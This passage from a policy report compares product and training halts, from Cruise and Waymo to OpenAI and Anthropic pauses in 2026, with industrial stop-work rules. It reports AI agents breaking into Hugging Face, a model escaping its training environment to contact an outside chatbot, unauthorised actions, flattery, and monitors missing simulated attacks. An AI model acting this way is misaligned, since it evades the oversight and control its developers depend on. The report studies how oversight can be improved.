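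Waymo had already paused freeway rides nationwide after similar incidents in May and gradually resumed them from late July. Its cars then entered construction areas again, so its first corrections had not solved the problem. This time the ban lasts until Waymo shows that its cars can safely handle construction sites, emergency vehicles and other hazards.

The pause could also cause injuries if passengers switch to cars driven by people. By Waymo's own analysis, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. That figure includes driving on other roads as well as freeways. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo's software keeps changing, which makes the older miles a less reliable guide.

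Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, never recovered after halting its driverless cars. In October 2023, one of the cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit, and California suspended Cruise's permits, a case Perez cites. Two days later, Cruise stopped its driverless cars in the rest of the country. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. However, California had also accused Cruise of withholding video of the accident, so a company that halts promptly and is honest about an accident may not end the same way.

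### Training pauses in 2026

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then decided separately when each kind of work could resume, and prioritized moving safety research into new, more secure environments.

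On 7 August, OpenAI decided that its unreleased model Astra might have a critical level of hacking ability and tightened the controls again. This delayed the model's release, as Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported three days later. OpenAI released the model, now called GPT-6 Astra, to a limited group of organisations on 3 September, and paying customers were due to get access within days (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)).

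Anthropic revealed at the end of August that it had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the pause followed two incidents reported in late July. In one, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Mills and Sabin (2026) note in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that Anthropic had previously said following its safety guardrails would make a pause unnecessary.

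On 20 September, an OpenAI research model found a gap in its restricted training environment and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that a monitor raised the alarm within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and it took about two and a half more hours for someone to end the run by hand.

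OpenAI announced a wider pause on 25 September, covering training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on US government websites (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). By 23 October, OpenAI had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). It planned to retrain the model that had escaped instead of continuing the old run.

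Three days after announcing that pause, OpenAI also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar" on safety (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026).

### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | Time to act | What stopped | Known cost | Terms of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, October 2023 | A car dragged a pedestrian | California, then Cruise elsewhere | About three weeks | All driverless cars | General Motors later closed the business | Driverless rides never returned |
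| Gemini, February 2024 | Users posted absurd historical images | Google | Days | Images of people | No figure for the pause itself | A new image model, after six months |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Users complained about flattery | OpenAI | Three days after full release | One update | Probably small | OpenAI kept the earlier version |
| Grok, July 2025 | Antisemitic posts | xAI | Same day | Text replies on X | Unpublished | New instructions, within days |
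| Grok, January 2026 | Sexualised images of real people | X and xAI | About two weeks | Free image-making in replies, then some edits for everyone | Unpublished | No return planned for the blocked edits |
| OpenAI training, July–August 2026 | The Hugging Face breach and evidence about Astra | OpenAI | Immediate for some research | Some training and internal use | "Great cost and delays" to research | Stricter security, approved one kind of work at a time |
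| Anthropic training, summer 2026 | Two incidents involving its agents | Anthropic | Unpublished | Some training of unreleased models | Unpublished | Resumed after several weeks |
| OpenAI training, September 2026 | A model escaped its training environment | OpenAI | Under three hours for the run, five days for the announced pause | Training, evaluation and tool use by top models | A competitive cost, with no figure | Security fixes and further testing |
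| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model fell short on safety | OpenAI | Before release | Public release | Unpublished | None announced with the decision |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Cars entered a closed construction area | California, then Waymo elsewhere | Six days | Driverless freeway rides | Unpublished | Proof that the cars can handle such hazards |

Every company except Cruise could keep selling something close to what it had stopped. Gemini still answered questions, Waymo still drove on city streets, and ChatGPT users got back a model they had been using days earlier. Most halts that have ended lasted less than two months, although the pause on Gemini's images lasted six.

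With Gemini, GPT-4o and both Grok scandals, journalists or users exposed the problem before the company acted. Regulators moved against Cruise and Waymo before either company acted, and governments were pressuring X before it tightened its limits on Grok's images.

These conditions make a halt easier, because visible harm increases the blame for carrying on and a substitute reduces the cost of stopping. In the running example, a complete halt costs the company $1 billion, and its threshold for halting is a 20 percent probability of harm. If it could prevent the same harm by removing one feature for $10 million, the threshold would be 0.2 percent. A company that removes a feature quickly might therefore still refuse to withdraw its main product over a much more likely danger.

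### Has a company made a costly halt on private evidence?

OpenAI's summer pause comes close. The company acted partly on its own tests of Astra, no regulator had ordered it to stop, and the delays to its research were expensive. Its new monitoring also used about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models did. In an interview quoted by the newsletter thezvi, Altman said unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

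But OpenAI was also under public pressure after the Hugging Face breach. It told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026), although its announcement listed the breach first among its reasons. OpenAI's safety framework had also already committed it to pause development at the critical threshold, Fortune reports. Continuing would have broken that published promise, which may have made the decision easier.

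The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example of acting on private evidence, because the public had never used the model. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview in April was similar. In both cases, though, the company held back a new model, so no customer lost a service.

A pause can also benefit the company. Nolan suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to look careful about safety without slowing down enough to lose customers, while both were reportedly preparing to go public. Pauses made for that reason could still be useful, but the reason might disappear once public attention moved on. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than companies deciding case by case.

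None of these companies withdrew its main product for weeks because of a danger that only its own staff had seen. Such a withdrawal would have broken the pattern completely. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, but only after the government issued a legal order.

### Why the public record is misleading

Customers notice when a company withdraws a popular product, but outsiders may learn that it stopped an internal project only months later, or never. For example, OpenAI disclosed only afterwards that it had paused internal deployment of a new model following incidents. Even California's order to Waymo became public only six days later, when the San Francisco Business Times reported it, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026).

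Decisions to carry on are even less likely to become public. OpenAI's decision to override its testers' doubts about a GPT-4o update became known because the update went badly and the company explained why. If users had liked the update, the doubts would probably have stayed private. The public therefore hears about ignored warnings mainly when they turn out to be right, and seldom hears about false alarms.

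An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose companies receive 1,000 serious warnings, of which 100 involve public harm and 900 stay internal. They halt after half of the public warnings and a tenth of the internal ones, making 50 public halts and 90 internal halts. Outsiders see all 100 public cases but learn of only nine internal halts and none of the internal decisions to carry on.

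Warnings lead to halts 14 percent of the time, but outsiders would count 59 halts in 109 cases and put the rate at 54 percent. Public harm preceded 36 percent of halts, though they would think it preceded 85 percent. The public record can therefore make companies look more willing to halt than they are, while hiding most of the halts they make on private evidence.

Perez's incident data do not solve this problem, because they leave out warnings that never led to a reported harm or near miss, whether or not the company halted.

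### What companies would need to disclose

To estimate how often a serious warning leads to a halt, researchers would need a count of all serious warnings, including those that did not lead to one. Companies would have to use the same definition of a serious warning, set in advance. Otherwise, a company that logged every minor alarm would appear to ignore far more warnings than one that logged only emergencies.

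For each warning, the company would record when it arrived, how likely the danger seemed at the time, who decided what to do and how long they took. If the company halted something, it would also record what stopped, what that cost and what evidence allowed work to resume. It would need to include staff requests that managers refused, and later note whether the danger had proved real or false, or was still uncertain.

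OpenAI's report on the September escape contains some of this information, including the times of the alarm and the manual stop, but it covers only one incident, which the company chose to publish. An outside auditor would need to compare the full log with monitoring alerts and internal messages to check that nothing was missing. The auditor would also need to interview staff, because publication would give managers a reason to keep warnings out of writing. Companies could delay publishing details of security flaws and still publish the totals.

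A single company's log would at first give only a rough estimate of how often serious warnings lead to a halt. If it recorded 20 serious warnings and two halts, the observed rate would be 10 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 to 32 percent. Combining several companies' logs would narrow that range if they used the same definitions.

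## Letting any worker stop the line

A log of warnings is of little use if staff don't report their concerns. Some industries try to prevent this by letting the people closest to a danger stop the work. Car workers can stop an assembly line, refinery workers can refuse a dangerous job, and pilots can abandon a landing, but how often they do so depends on much more than having the right.

### Toyota's andon cord

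In Toyota's factories, a worker who notices a problem pulls a cord above the assembly line or presses a button. Toyota calls the system andon, after the Japanese word for a lantern. According to Toyota's description, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), a numbered lamp on a large board shows which workstation needs help, and a team leader hurries there while the line keeps moving. If they solve the problem before that station's job is due to end, the line doesn't stop. Otherwise it stops at the end of the job, which keeps the stations synchronized and makes restarting easier.

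Most pulls of the cord end without stopping the line, according to Lean Blog (2026), so workers can reasonably pull it over a slight doubt. Suppose a defect costs $500 to repair later and stopping the line costs $1,000. If every pull stopped the line, pulling the cord would not be worthwhile even for a certain defect. But if a pull uses $5 of a team leader's time and only one in 50 stops the line, the average pull costs $25. Pulling the cord is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a defect is above 5 percent.

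The worker may also have personal reasons not to pull the cord. Mark Graban, the manufacturing consultant who writes Lean Blog, points out that pulling it lights a lamp with the worker's station number on it and brings a supervisor over, while a missed defect turns up later, somewhere else, and isn't traced to anyone. He thinks workers learn whether it is safe to pull the cord from how the supervisor reacts, especially when they have been wrong twice in a row. If the supervisor thanks them anyway, they face almost no blame for a false alarm.

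Workers find it easier to pull the cord when others pull it often. Each time someone pulls it and nothing bad happens to them, their colleagues have more reason to expect the same. Team leaders also get practice at responding. One pull among hundreds attracts little attention, but where stops are rare, somebody has to explain each one.

### Factories that copied the cord

In 2007, BBC News' *The triumph of lean production* reported that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled it twice a week. The article blamed generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers.

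Lean Blog's *Did Ford’s Andon Cord Problem Ever Get Fixed?* (2026) describes Ford's serious effort to copy Toyota. Ford worked with former staff from Toyota's Georgetown plant for about two years and created team leaders to respond when workers pulled the cord. Its finance staff then found that a sister plant without team leaders had similar output and quality, and Ford dropped the role. After that, workers who pulled the cord had less reason to expect anyone to come.

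The two figures are nearly twenty years old and are not adjusted for plant size, though size could hardly explain a thousandfold gap. Graban's informants mostly left Ford between 2003 and 2008, so they can tell us little about later years. For Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), he read about sixty online reviews by workers at three Ford plants, and some by workers at other companies. One BMW worker in South Carolina advised colleagues, "Dont stop the line for anything." A worker at Hino, a truck maker then owned by Toyota, complained that team leaders were too busy filling in at workstations to help anyone. Graban accepts that the sample is too small and haphazard to show how these plants operate.

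He also saw a factory improve. In the 1990s he worked at a General Motors engine plant in Livonia, Michigan, where managers told workers to keep the line running even when they wanted to stop for quality checks. A new manager, who had studied Toyota's methods at a factory Toyota ran jointly with GM, told 800 staff that management would no longer blame workers. Within a few years the plant rose from among the worst to the top quarter. Other changes may have contributed, but the case suggests that a company can change these habits without replacing its workforce.

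### Stop-work authority at refineries

Many hazardous industries give every worker stop-work authority, the right to halt a job that looks unsafe. Chevron had such a policy on 6 August 2012, when staff found a leaking pipe at its refinery in Richmond, California. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) describes how the unit kept running while firefighters stripped insulation from the pipe to find the leak. A small fire broke out, and they carried on. Some people there recommended a shutdown, but none formally used their stop-work authority. The pipe then ruptured and a cloud of vapour caught fire, endangering 19 workers. About 15,000 residents sought medical attention.

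One employee asked whether they should stop and reconsider, and a manager replied that it was an emergency. The employee gave up and later told investigators, "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself".

The refinery had evidence of this reluctance. In a 2008 survey of 389 operators and mechanics, 95 percent wanted to be able to stop any unsafe work they saw, but only 68 percent said they would. By 2010, the share who thought stopping work could get people into trouble had risen from 7 to 12 percent. Only 39 percent thought people would stop unsafe work and know they would be supported.

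Workers at the Richmond refinery used their stop-work authority for smaller problems, such as missing protective equipment or a skipped procedural step. Shutting down a whole unit was harder, because one person had to contradict a group already handling an emergency. The Chemical Safety Board concluded that refineries should not rely on stop-work authority in such moments and should decide beforehand which leaks require a shutdown.

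California rewrote its refinery safety rule after the fire. The new rule, published by the California Department of Industrial Relations and in force since October 2017, lets any employee or contractor's employee refuse a task that could reasonably cause death or serious injury. They may also recommend shutting down all or part of a process, but the qualified operator in charge of the unit has the authority to order the shutdown.

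Separating the two rights makes sense because an abrupt stop in a process plant can, as Perez explains, cause the release it was meant to prevent. Somebody who understands the whole unit should therefore carry out the shutdown. The employer must also keep a record of every recommendation and every shutdown, which makes a worker's warning harder to ignore. But the rule does not require refineries to publish these records, so outsiders can't tell how often operators accept a recommendation. People at Richmond had also recommended a shutdown, and even an operator with clear authority might have given in to the same pressure.

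An oil industry association sued over the rule in 2019. In a 2024 settlement, the state agreed to propose changes to the rule, including how employees take part in safety work. The California Senate Labor Committee's *Refinery and chemical plants* (2026) analyses a bill that would write the existing stop-work procedures into statute before the state changes the rule. The state held a hearing on its proposed changes in January 2026, but the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* lists no effective date for them.

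### Why pilots seldom abandon a landing

Airline pilots have more definite instructions than refinery workers. If an approach is unstable below a set height, most airlines require the crew to go around, meaning to abandon the landing and climb away. About 4 percent of approaches are unstable, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017). Crews go around in only about 3 percent of those, so out of 100,000 approaches, about 4,000 would be unstable and about 120 of those would end in a go-around.

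Fear of punishment does not explain the low rate. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017) reports a survey of 2,340 pilots from around the world. Depending on the group, 3 to 7 percent said their company reprimanded pilots for going around, while 43 to 50 percent said it reprimanded them for continuing an unstable approach.

Pilots who had recently made both a go-around (an abandoned landing) and a landing described one of the two, chosen at random. On a six-point scale, the average danger rating was 4.2 for go-arounds and about 2.4 for landings. Many pilots also considered their company's criteria unrealistic. Across the whole survey, 56 percent of those who described a go-around remembered a crew member urging one, compared with 13 percent of those who described a landing. Managers paid little attention to the problem. The survey for managers attracted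 880 visits, but only 164 people completed it.

These pilots were recalling events from about three years earlier, and their memories may have changed to fit what they did. Those who went around had also faced wind shear and poor visibility more often, so part of the difference in perceived danger probably reflected a difference in actual danger.

Continuing an unstable approach is not always a mistake. Crews report that about one in ten go-arounds has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits, and Blajev and Curtis accept that the guidelines may require go-arounds when the danger is very low. But a couple of airlines said that nearly all their crews complied, so the 3 percent compliance rate is not inevitable. The project recommended more realistic criteria, automatic cockpit alerts, and non-punitive follow-up whenever a crew lands from an unstable approach.

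Removing blame therefore solves only part of the problem. The person who decides has less to lose by stopping, but a pilot who sees little danger still has no reason to stop.

### Does it help if people feel safe to speak?

Amy Edmondson, a professor at Harvard Business School, defines psychological safety as a team's shared belief that its members can take risks such as admitting a mistake or questioning a decision. In a 1996 study of hospital wards, she found that better-led nursing teams seemed to make more medication errors. The most likely explanation was that their nurses were more willing to report them. A developer that encourages staff to raise concerns should similarly expect to hear more of them at first, and would be wrong to treat the increase as a failure.

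Edmondson's 1999 study of 51 teams at a furniture manufacturer linked psychological safety to asking for help, discussing errors and seeking feedback. A 2017 meta-analysis covering more than 22,000 people found similar links across many workplaces. But most of this research relies on surveys taken at one time. Good teams may make people feel safe, rather than the reverse, and people who like their team may rate everything about it highly. Very few studies measure whether anyone stopped an expensive operation.

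In the survey of pilots, those recalling a landing said they were just as willing to challenge their colleagues as those recalling a go-around. General willingness to speak up may matter less than whether somebody notices the danger and raises it at the right moment.

People also stay silent because they think speaking up is pointless. Graban believes this is more common than fear, and that workers often go quiet after reporting a problem several times and seeing nothing change. The Chemical Safety Board cites a survey of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, who stepped in on only 39 percent of the unsafe acts they saw. They worried that the other person would get angry, and they also doubted they could get the person to stop. OpenAI gave its testers a similar reason for doubt when it launched its GPT-4o update in April 2025 despite their unease.

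### Who could pause what at an AI company

No frontier developer appears to have published a rule that lets any employee halt a training run or a release. The nearest published example is OpenAI's instruction, after the Hugging Face breach, to pause suspicious activity unless responders identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Like the andon cord, it gives people a short time to resolve a doubt before work stops. But it applies only to staff who handle alerts, so it doesn't cover a researcher who notices something odd.

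A short pause in training is fairly cheap, because developers regularly save copies of a model as it trains and can restart from the latest one. If a run used 100,000 chips at a hypothetical price of $2 per chip per hour, an hour's pause would cost about $200,000, plus a little repeated work. A hundred such pauses would cost about $20 million, or 2 percent of a $1 billion training run.

Withdrawing a model that customers depend on is more like shutting down a refinery unit, and a developer could divide the authority to do it in the same way. The time limits below are only suggestions.

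| What stops | Who could order it | For how long | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent or test | Anyone working on it | One hour | A team leader investigates and either restarts it or extends the pause |
| A training run | Anyone on the training or safety teams | Four hours | A named manager must give written reasons for restarting |
| A release | Any senior member of the safety team | Three days | Executives decide, and the board sees the objection |
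| A model in public use | A named executive on duty, though any employee could recommend it | Until a scheduled review | The employee receives a written answer |

Limiting each power to people who know the work would reduce mistakes and sabotage. The company would need enough people to investigate each stop, since a team leader without time to do so would probably just restart the run. The company could check whether these powers were working by asking who had used them in the past month and what had happened to those people afterwards.

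Letting any worker call a short pause would work best for problems that people can check quickly, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment. A team leader at Toyota can see within a minute whether a seat belt fits. But nobody can find out in four hours whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, so a short pause would only pass that question to managers.

Letting any worker stop the line would also not help staff who misjudge a warning. Like most pilots on an unstable approach, OpenAI's on-call staff thought the situation was under control when they let the agents' test continue after the alert in June 2026.

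### What the law protects

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected employees of frontier AI developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. If these employees have reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public, the developer may not punish them for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or their own managers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It gives the same protection to reports that the developer has broken SB 53.

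California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter. This should make concerns harder to ignore. But an engineer outside the safety team may not qualify for the law's whistleblower protections, although other California law protects employees who report illegal conduct. SB 53 protects people who disclose a danger but does not protect those who pause a training run without permission.

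According to a summary by the California Senate Labor Committee, an older California law forbids employers to fire someone for refusing work that would break safety standards and create a real hazard to that person or their colleagues. A researcher who refused to train a model because it might harm strangers would struggle to rely on this law, since it covers only hazards to workers. A developer could fill this gap by promising in its employment contracts not to punish anyone for ordering a pause in good faith, even if the danger turned out not to be real.

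### Leaving instead of stopping

Some staff have resigned instead. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reported a surge of public attention to AI risk. By early October David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026).

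A resignation can warn the public and embarrass a company, but it does not stop a model, and it removes someone who might have noticed the next danger. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged safety-minded staff to leave the frontier developers. Their leaving could put pressure on the companies, but it would also leave fewer people inside who would want to halt a model.

Two resignations are weak evidence about thousands of employees, and many more signed the "Pacing the Frontier" statement and stayed. There is also no public record that Coxon or Robinson asked to halt a particular model and was refused. They may have objected to their company's whole direction, which a four-hour pause would not have changed. Developers could ask everyone who leaves a safety team whether they ever wanted to stop something, whether they tried, and what happened. Publishing the totals would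 show whether staff were leaving because they could not stop dangerous work or because they disagreed with the company's aims.

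## Halts decided in advance: automatic triggers and default pauses

An employee who has the right to stop dangerous work must still choose to use it, often alone and in a hurry. With a halt rule, the company makes most of that choice earlier, under less pressure. It decides which event triggers a halt and who carries it out before anyone knows which model or customers the company will lose by halting. When the event happens, the person on duty only has to recognise it and follow the instructions.

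A written rule also changes who gets blamed, because it protects people who obey it and makes disobedience easy to trace. In the earlier example, a decision-maker whose missed halts were hard to trace, and whose justified halts usually looked like false alarms, would not halt until the chance of danger reached 83 percent. If a rule cut the blame for a false alarm to a tenth and made every missed halt traceable, that threshold would fall to about 1 percent.

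The disadvantage is that a rule cannot reflect circumstances its drafters did not foresee. Suppose a trigger occurs 100 times across the industry and five of those cases are real dangers. As in the running example, each halt costs $1 billion and each disaster $50 billion.

| Who decides | Halts ordered | Disasters prevented | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluctant managers | 6 | 1 | $44 billion |
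| A rule that always halts | 100 | 5 | $150 billion |
| Managers with good judgement who act on it | 24 | 4 | $176 billion |

With these invented figures, a crude rule does much better than reluctant managers, even though 95 of its 100 halts are false alarms. It does slightly worse than good managers, so the case for a rule depends on how reluctant managers really are.

### Stock-market circuit breakers

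US exchanges stop all share trading automatically when prices fall far enough, so nobody has to decide whether investors are right to sell. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies, falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. A 13 percent fall stops trading for another 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall ends it for the day. The first two triggers apply only before 3:25 p.m.

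Before 2020, these circuit breakers had last stopped the market in 1997, according to IFLR's *PRIMER*. They stopped it again on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020 (Sunshine Profits). On 12 March, the index fell 7 percent and trading stopped at 9:36 a.m., six minutes after the opening bell (Morris, 2020, *Circuit breakers kick in on Wall Street for second time*). The index never reached the 13 percent trigger, although it closed 12 percent down on 16 March.

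A predictable trigger may cause the rush it is meant to prevent. BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* describes this "magnet effect", in which traders sell faster to finish before the pause. It also says that academic studies generally describe circuit breakers as prudent but offer little evidence that they calm trading afterwards.

Research by WFE, the stock exchanges' trade body, found that traders held back just before the four trading halts of March 2020, rather than rushing to trade, and that prices steadied after trading resumed. WFE may not be impartial, because its members run the circuit breakers, and four halts in one crisis are a small sample.

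China's experience was much worse. In January 2016 it introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes when share prices fell 5 percent and closed the market for the day when they fell 7 percent. On 7 January, prices reached the second trigger about a minute after trading resumed from the first halt. Regulators suspended the system that evening, on its fourth day. Because the two triggers were so close together, anyone who wanted to sell had good reason to do so before the market closed.

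AI developers could rush in a similar way. A team approaching a capability threshold might release its model early, or finish its riskiest experiments before the pause began. A mild first step, such as cutting off a model's internet access, would give developers less reason to hurry than a complete stop.

Triggers can also become outdated. In 1997, US circuit breakers halted trading when the Dow Jones index fell by 350 or 550 points. Share prices had risen so much that a fall of about 7 percent closed the market early, and regulators later switched to percentages. An AI rule based on a fixed amount of computing power could become outdated in the same way.

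### Nuclear shutdown rules

A US nuclear plant must shut down when important safety equipment stays broken for too long, even if the reactor is running normally. The plant's licence lists the equipment that must work and how long operators have to repair it. At a typical plant with two emergency diesel generators, operators have 72 hours to repair one that fails, though some plants have longer. If both fail, they have two hours to get one working. If they miss either deadline, they must stop the nuclear reaction within about six hours and cool the reactor within about 36.

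The licence also covers failures it doesn't list. If operators have no specific instructions for a situation, they must usually begin shutdown preparations within an hour. Separate automatic systems stop the reactor in seconds if, for example, its pressure moves outside safe limits.

Operators only have to know that a generator is broken, which is much easier to establish than the likelihood of an accident. An AI developer could copy this by making the failure of a safeguard the trigger for a halt. If the monitoring of a training run stopped working, for instance, staff might have four hours to repair it before they had to stop the run. They could apply this rule without agreeing on how dangerous the model was.

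A shutdown rule still fails if nobody checks for the trigger. In 2001 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wanted the reactor at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio inspected for cracks by the end of the year. Its staff drafted a shutdown order, but the agency let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The plant's licence required a shutdown for a leak of this kind, but nobody had confirmed the leak. The agency's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the delay.

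### Range safety

At US launch sites, a range safety officer can destroy a rocket that strays towards people. Before launch, analysts draw lines on a map that debris must not cross. During flight, the officer watches where the rocket would land if its engines stopped. If that point crosses a line, the officer sends a command that destroys the rocket. The officer may also have to act after losing track of the rocket for too long.

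The officer traditionally works for the launch site, not the team flying the rocket, so the mission's success matters less to the officer's career. The officer also doesn't need to know why the rocket has gone off course.

After Challenger broke apart, its two boosters kept flying out of control. The range safety officer destroyed them about 37 seconds later, without the hours of argument that had preceded the launch.

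Destroying a stray rocket is an easier decision than halting an AI model, because the rocket's mission has usually failed already, while a model that sets off a trigger may still be earning $100 million a day. A rocket's position is also much easier to measure than a model's danger.

On many launches, a computer aboard the rocket now applies the rules for when to destroy it. This removes human hesitation, but the equipment can still fail. When SpaceX's Starship lost control on its first full test flight in April 2023, the onboard system set off its explosives, but the rocket took about 40 seconds to break up, much longer than planned.

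### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI adopted a default pause after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a probable breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's rule requires the people who want to continue an activity to show that nothing is wrong. If people disagree or run out of time, the activity stops. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the engineers who wanted to wait had to show that the rocket would fail.

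This is sensible when a pause is cheap. At the earlier price of $200,000 an hour, a four-hour pause in a large training run costs $800,000. If a breach would cost $100 million, the pause is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real breach exceeds 0.8 percent. In the earlier example of a fairly accurate monitor, a single alarm meant a 0.9 percent chance of a real breach, which is just above that threshold.

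The rule helps people who are unsure, but not those who are confident and wrong. The staff who dismissed the alert in June 2026 might still have called it a false alarm within the 30 minutes.

It also covers only part of OpenAI's work. In August it applied to reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools, and to any internal tool use by Astra. OpenAI aims to issue each alert within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something, so a dangerous activity could continue for about an hour before anyone had to pause it.

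OpenAI wants shutdown to happen without a human decision in the most urgent cases. According to The Next Web (2026), the company told two members of Congress on 2 September that it was building automated shutdown. But its automatic shutdown failed when a model escaped its training environment later that month.

An automatic trigger also cannot respond to behaviour that the monitor misses. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, the monitor never detected 20 of them in ten trials and detected only eight every time.

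### What the safety frameworks would halt

Developers' safety frameworks contain broader halt rules, mostly for models not yet available to the public. The table compares OpenAI's 2025 framework with the 2026 versions from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which Perez examined.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | A model reaches a "Critical" capability | Serious risk, combined with clear or strong evidence about competitors | Too much risk remains after safeguards |
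| What the company holds back | Further development | Development and release, as needed | Release |
| Rule for halting a released model | None, though doubts about safeguards lead to a review | None | None |

The wording of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) supports Perez's finding that these documents don't provide for halting a model already in use. OpenAI promises to check any evidence that its safeguards are failing and to review the safeguards, which it can do faster in an emergency. A nuclear plant in the equivalent position would have a deadline for shutting down.

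OpenAI's board can also "reverse a decision", which could include the decision to release a model. The board therefore appears to have the authority to halt released models, but no rule about when to use it.

All three companies have also signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. According to Perez, the code commits them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary when its risks are unacceptable, but each company decides for itself whether the risks are unacceptable. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026) also covers incident response and loss of control, but Perez's survey does not include it, so the finding may not hold for everything OpenAI has promised.

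OpenAI stops some individual tasks in its released products. According to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for software developers, an automatic system can end a conversation if the model's reasoning or actions look dangerous. Stopping one task causes little disruption, so the company can accept many false alarms, but withdrawing the whole model would need a different rule.

### How OpenAI's halt rule worked for Astra

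OpenAI had to apply its halt condition in August 2026. Its framework requires it to halt development of a model with Critical hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. The framework doesn't define "many". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, calls the lower "High" threshold for hacking vague and the Critical one extremely high. It argues that misuse is less of a concern when a company runs the model itself, because the company can withdraw it. The framework, however, has no rule for when to withdraw a model.

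OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) shows that the company acted before it was certain that Astra had reached the framework's threshold. This was cautious, since the framework's halt condition applies to models that reach the threshold.

The halt was only partial, and on 28 August OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model had reached the Critical threshold. OpenAI had introduced new security requirements before the restart, so it may have followed its framework exactly. But it wrote those requirements itself and judged whether it had met them.

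Some of its evidence was encouraging. In tests that tempted models to attack surrounding computer systems instead of doing their assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack them 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did. But a company that wants to restart has a reason to choose favourable tests and to stop looking for problems once it has passed them. Under the framework, the chief executive or a chosen delegate also makes the final decision. An internal safety group gives advice, but the chief executive appoints its members and can decide without it.

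The company can also rewrite the rule. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios reported that OpenAI was still rewriting the document in mid-August 2026 and that most of it dated from 2023. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy since September 2023. Five were published between February and July 2026, including the one that dropped its promise to pause unilaterally.

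Frequent revision can keep triggers from becoming outdated, as the stock-market triggers had by 1997. But US exchanges need Securities and Exchange Commission approval to change their circuit breakers, and a nuclear plant needs its regulator's approval to relax its shutdown limits. California requires large AI developers to publish and explain significant changes to their frameworks within 30 days, but doesn't require them to get approval first.

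A waiting period would keep a company from loosening a halt rule to avoid halting a model it was already worried about. Weaker rules would apply only to models whose training began after the change, while stricter rules could take effect at once.

### Who should hold the trigger?

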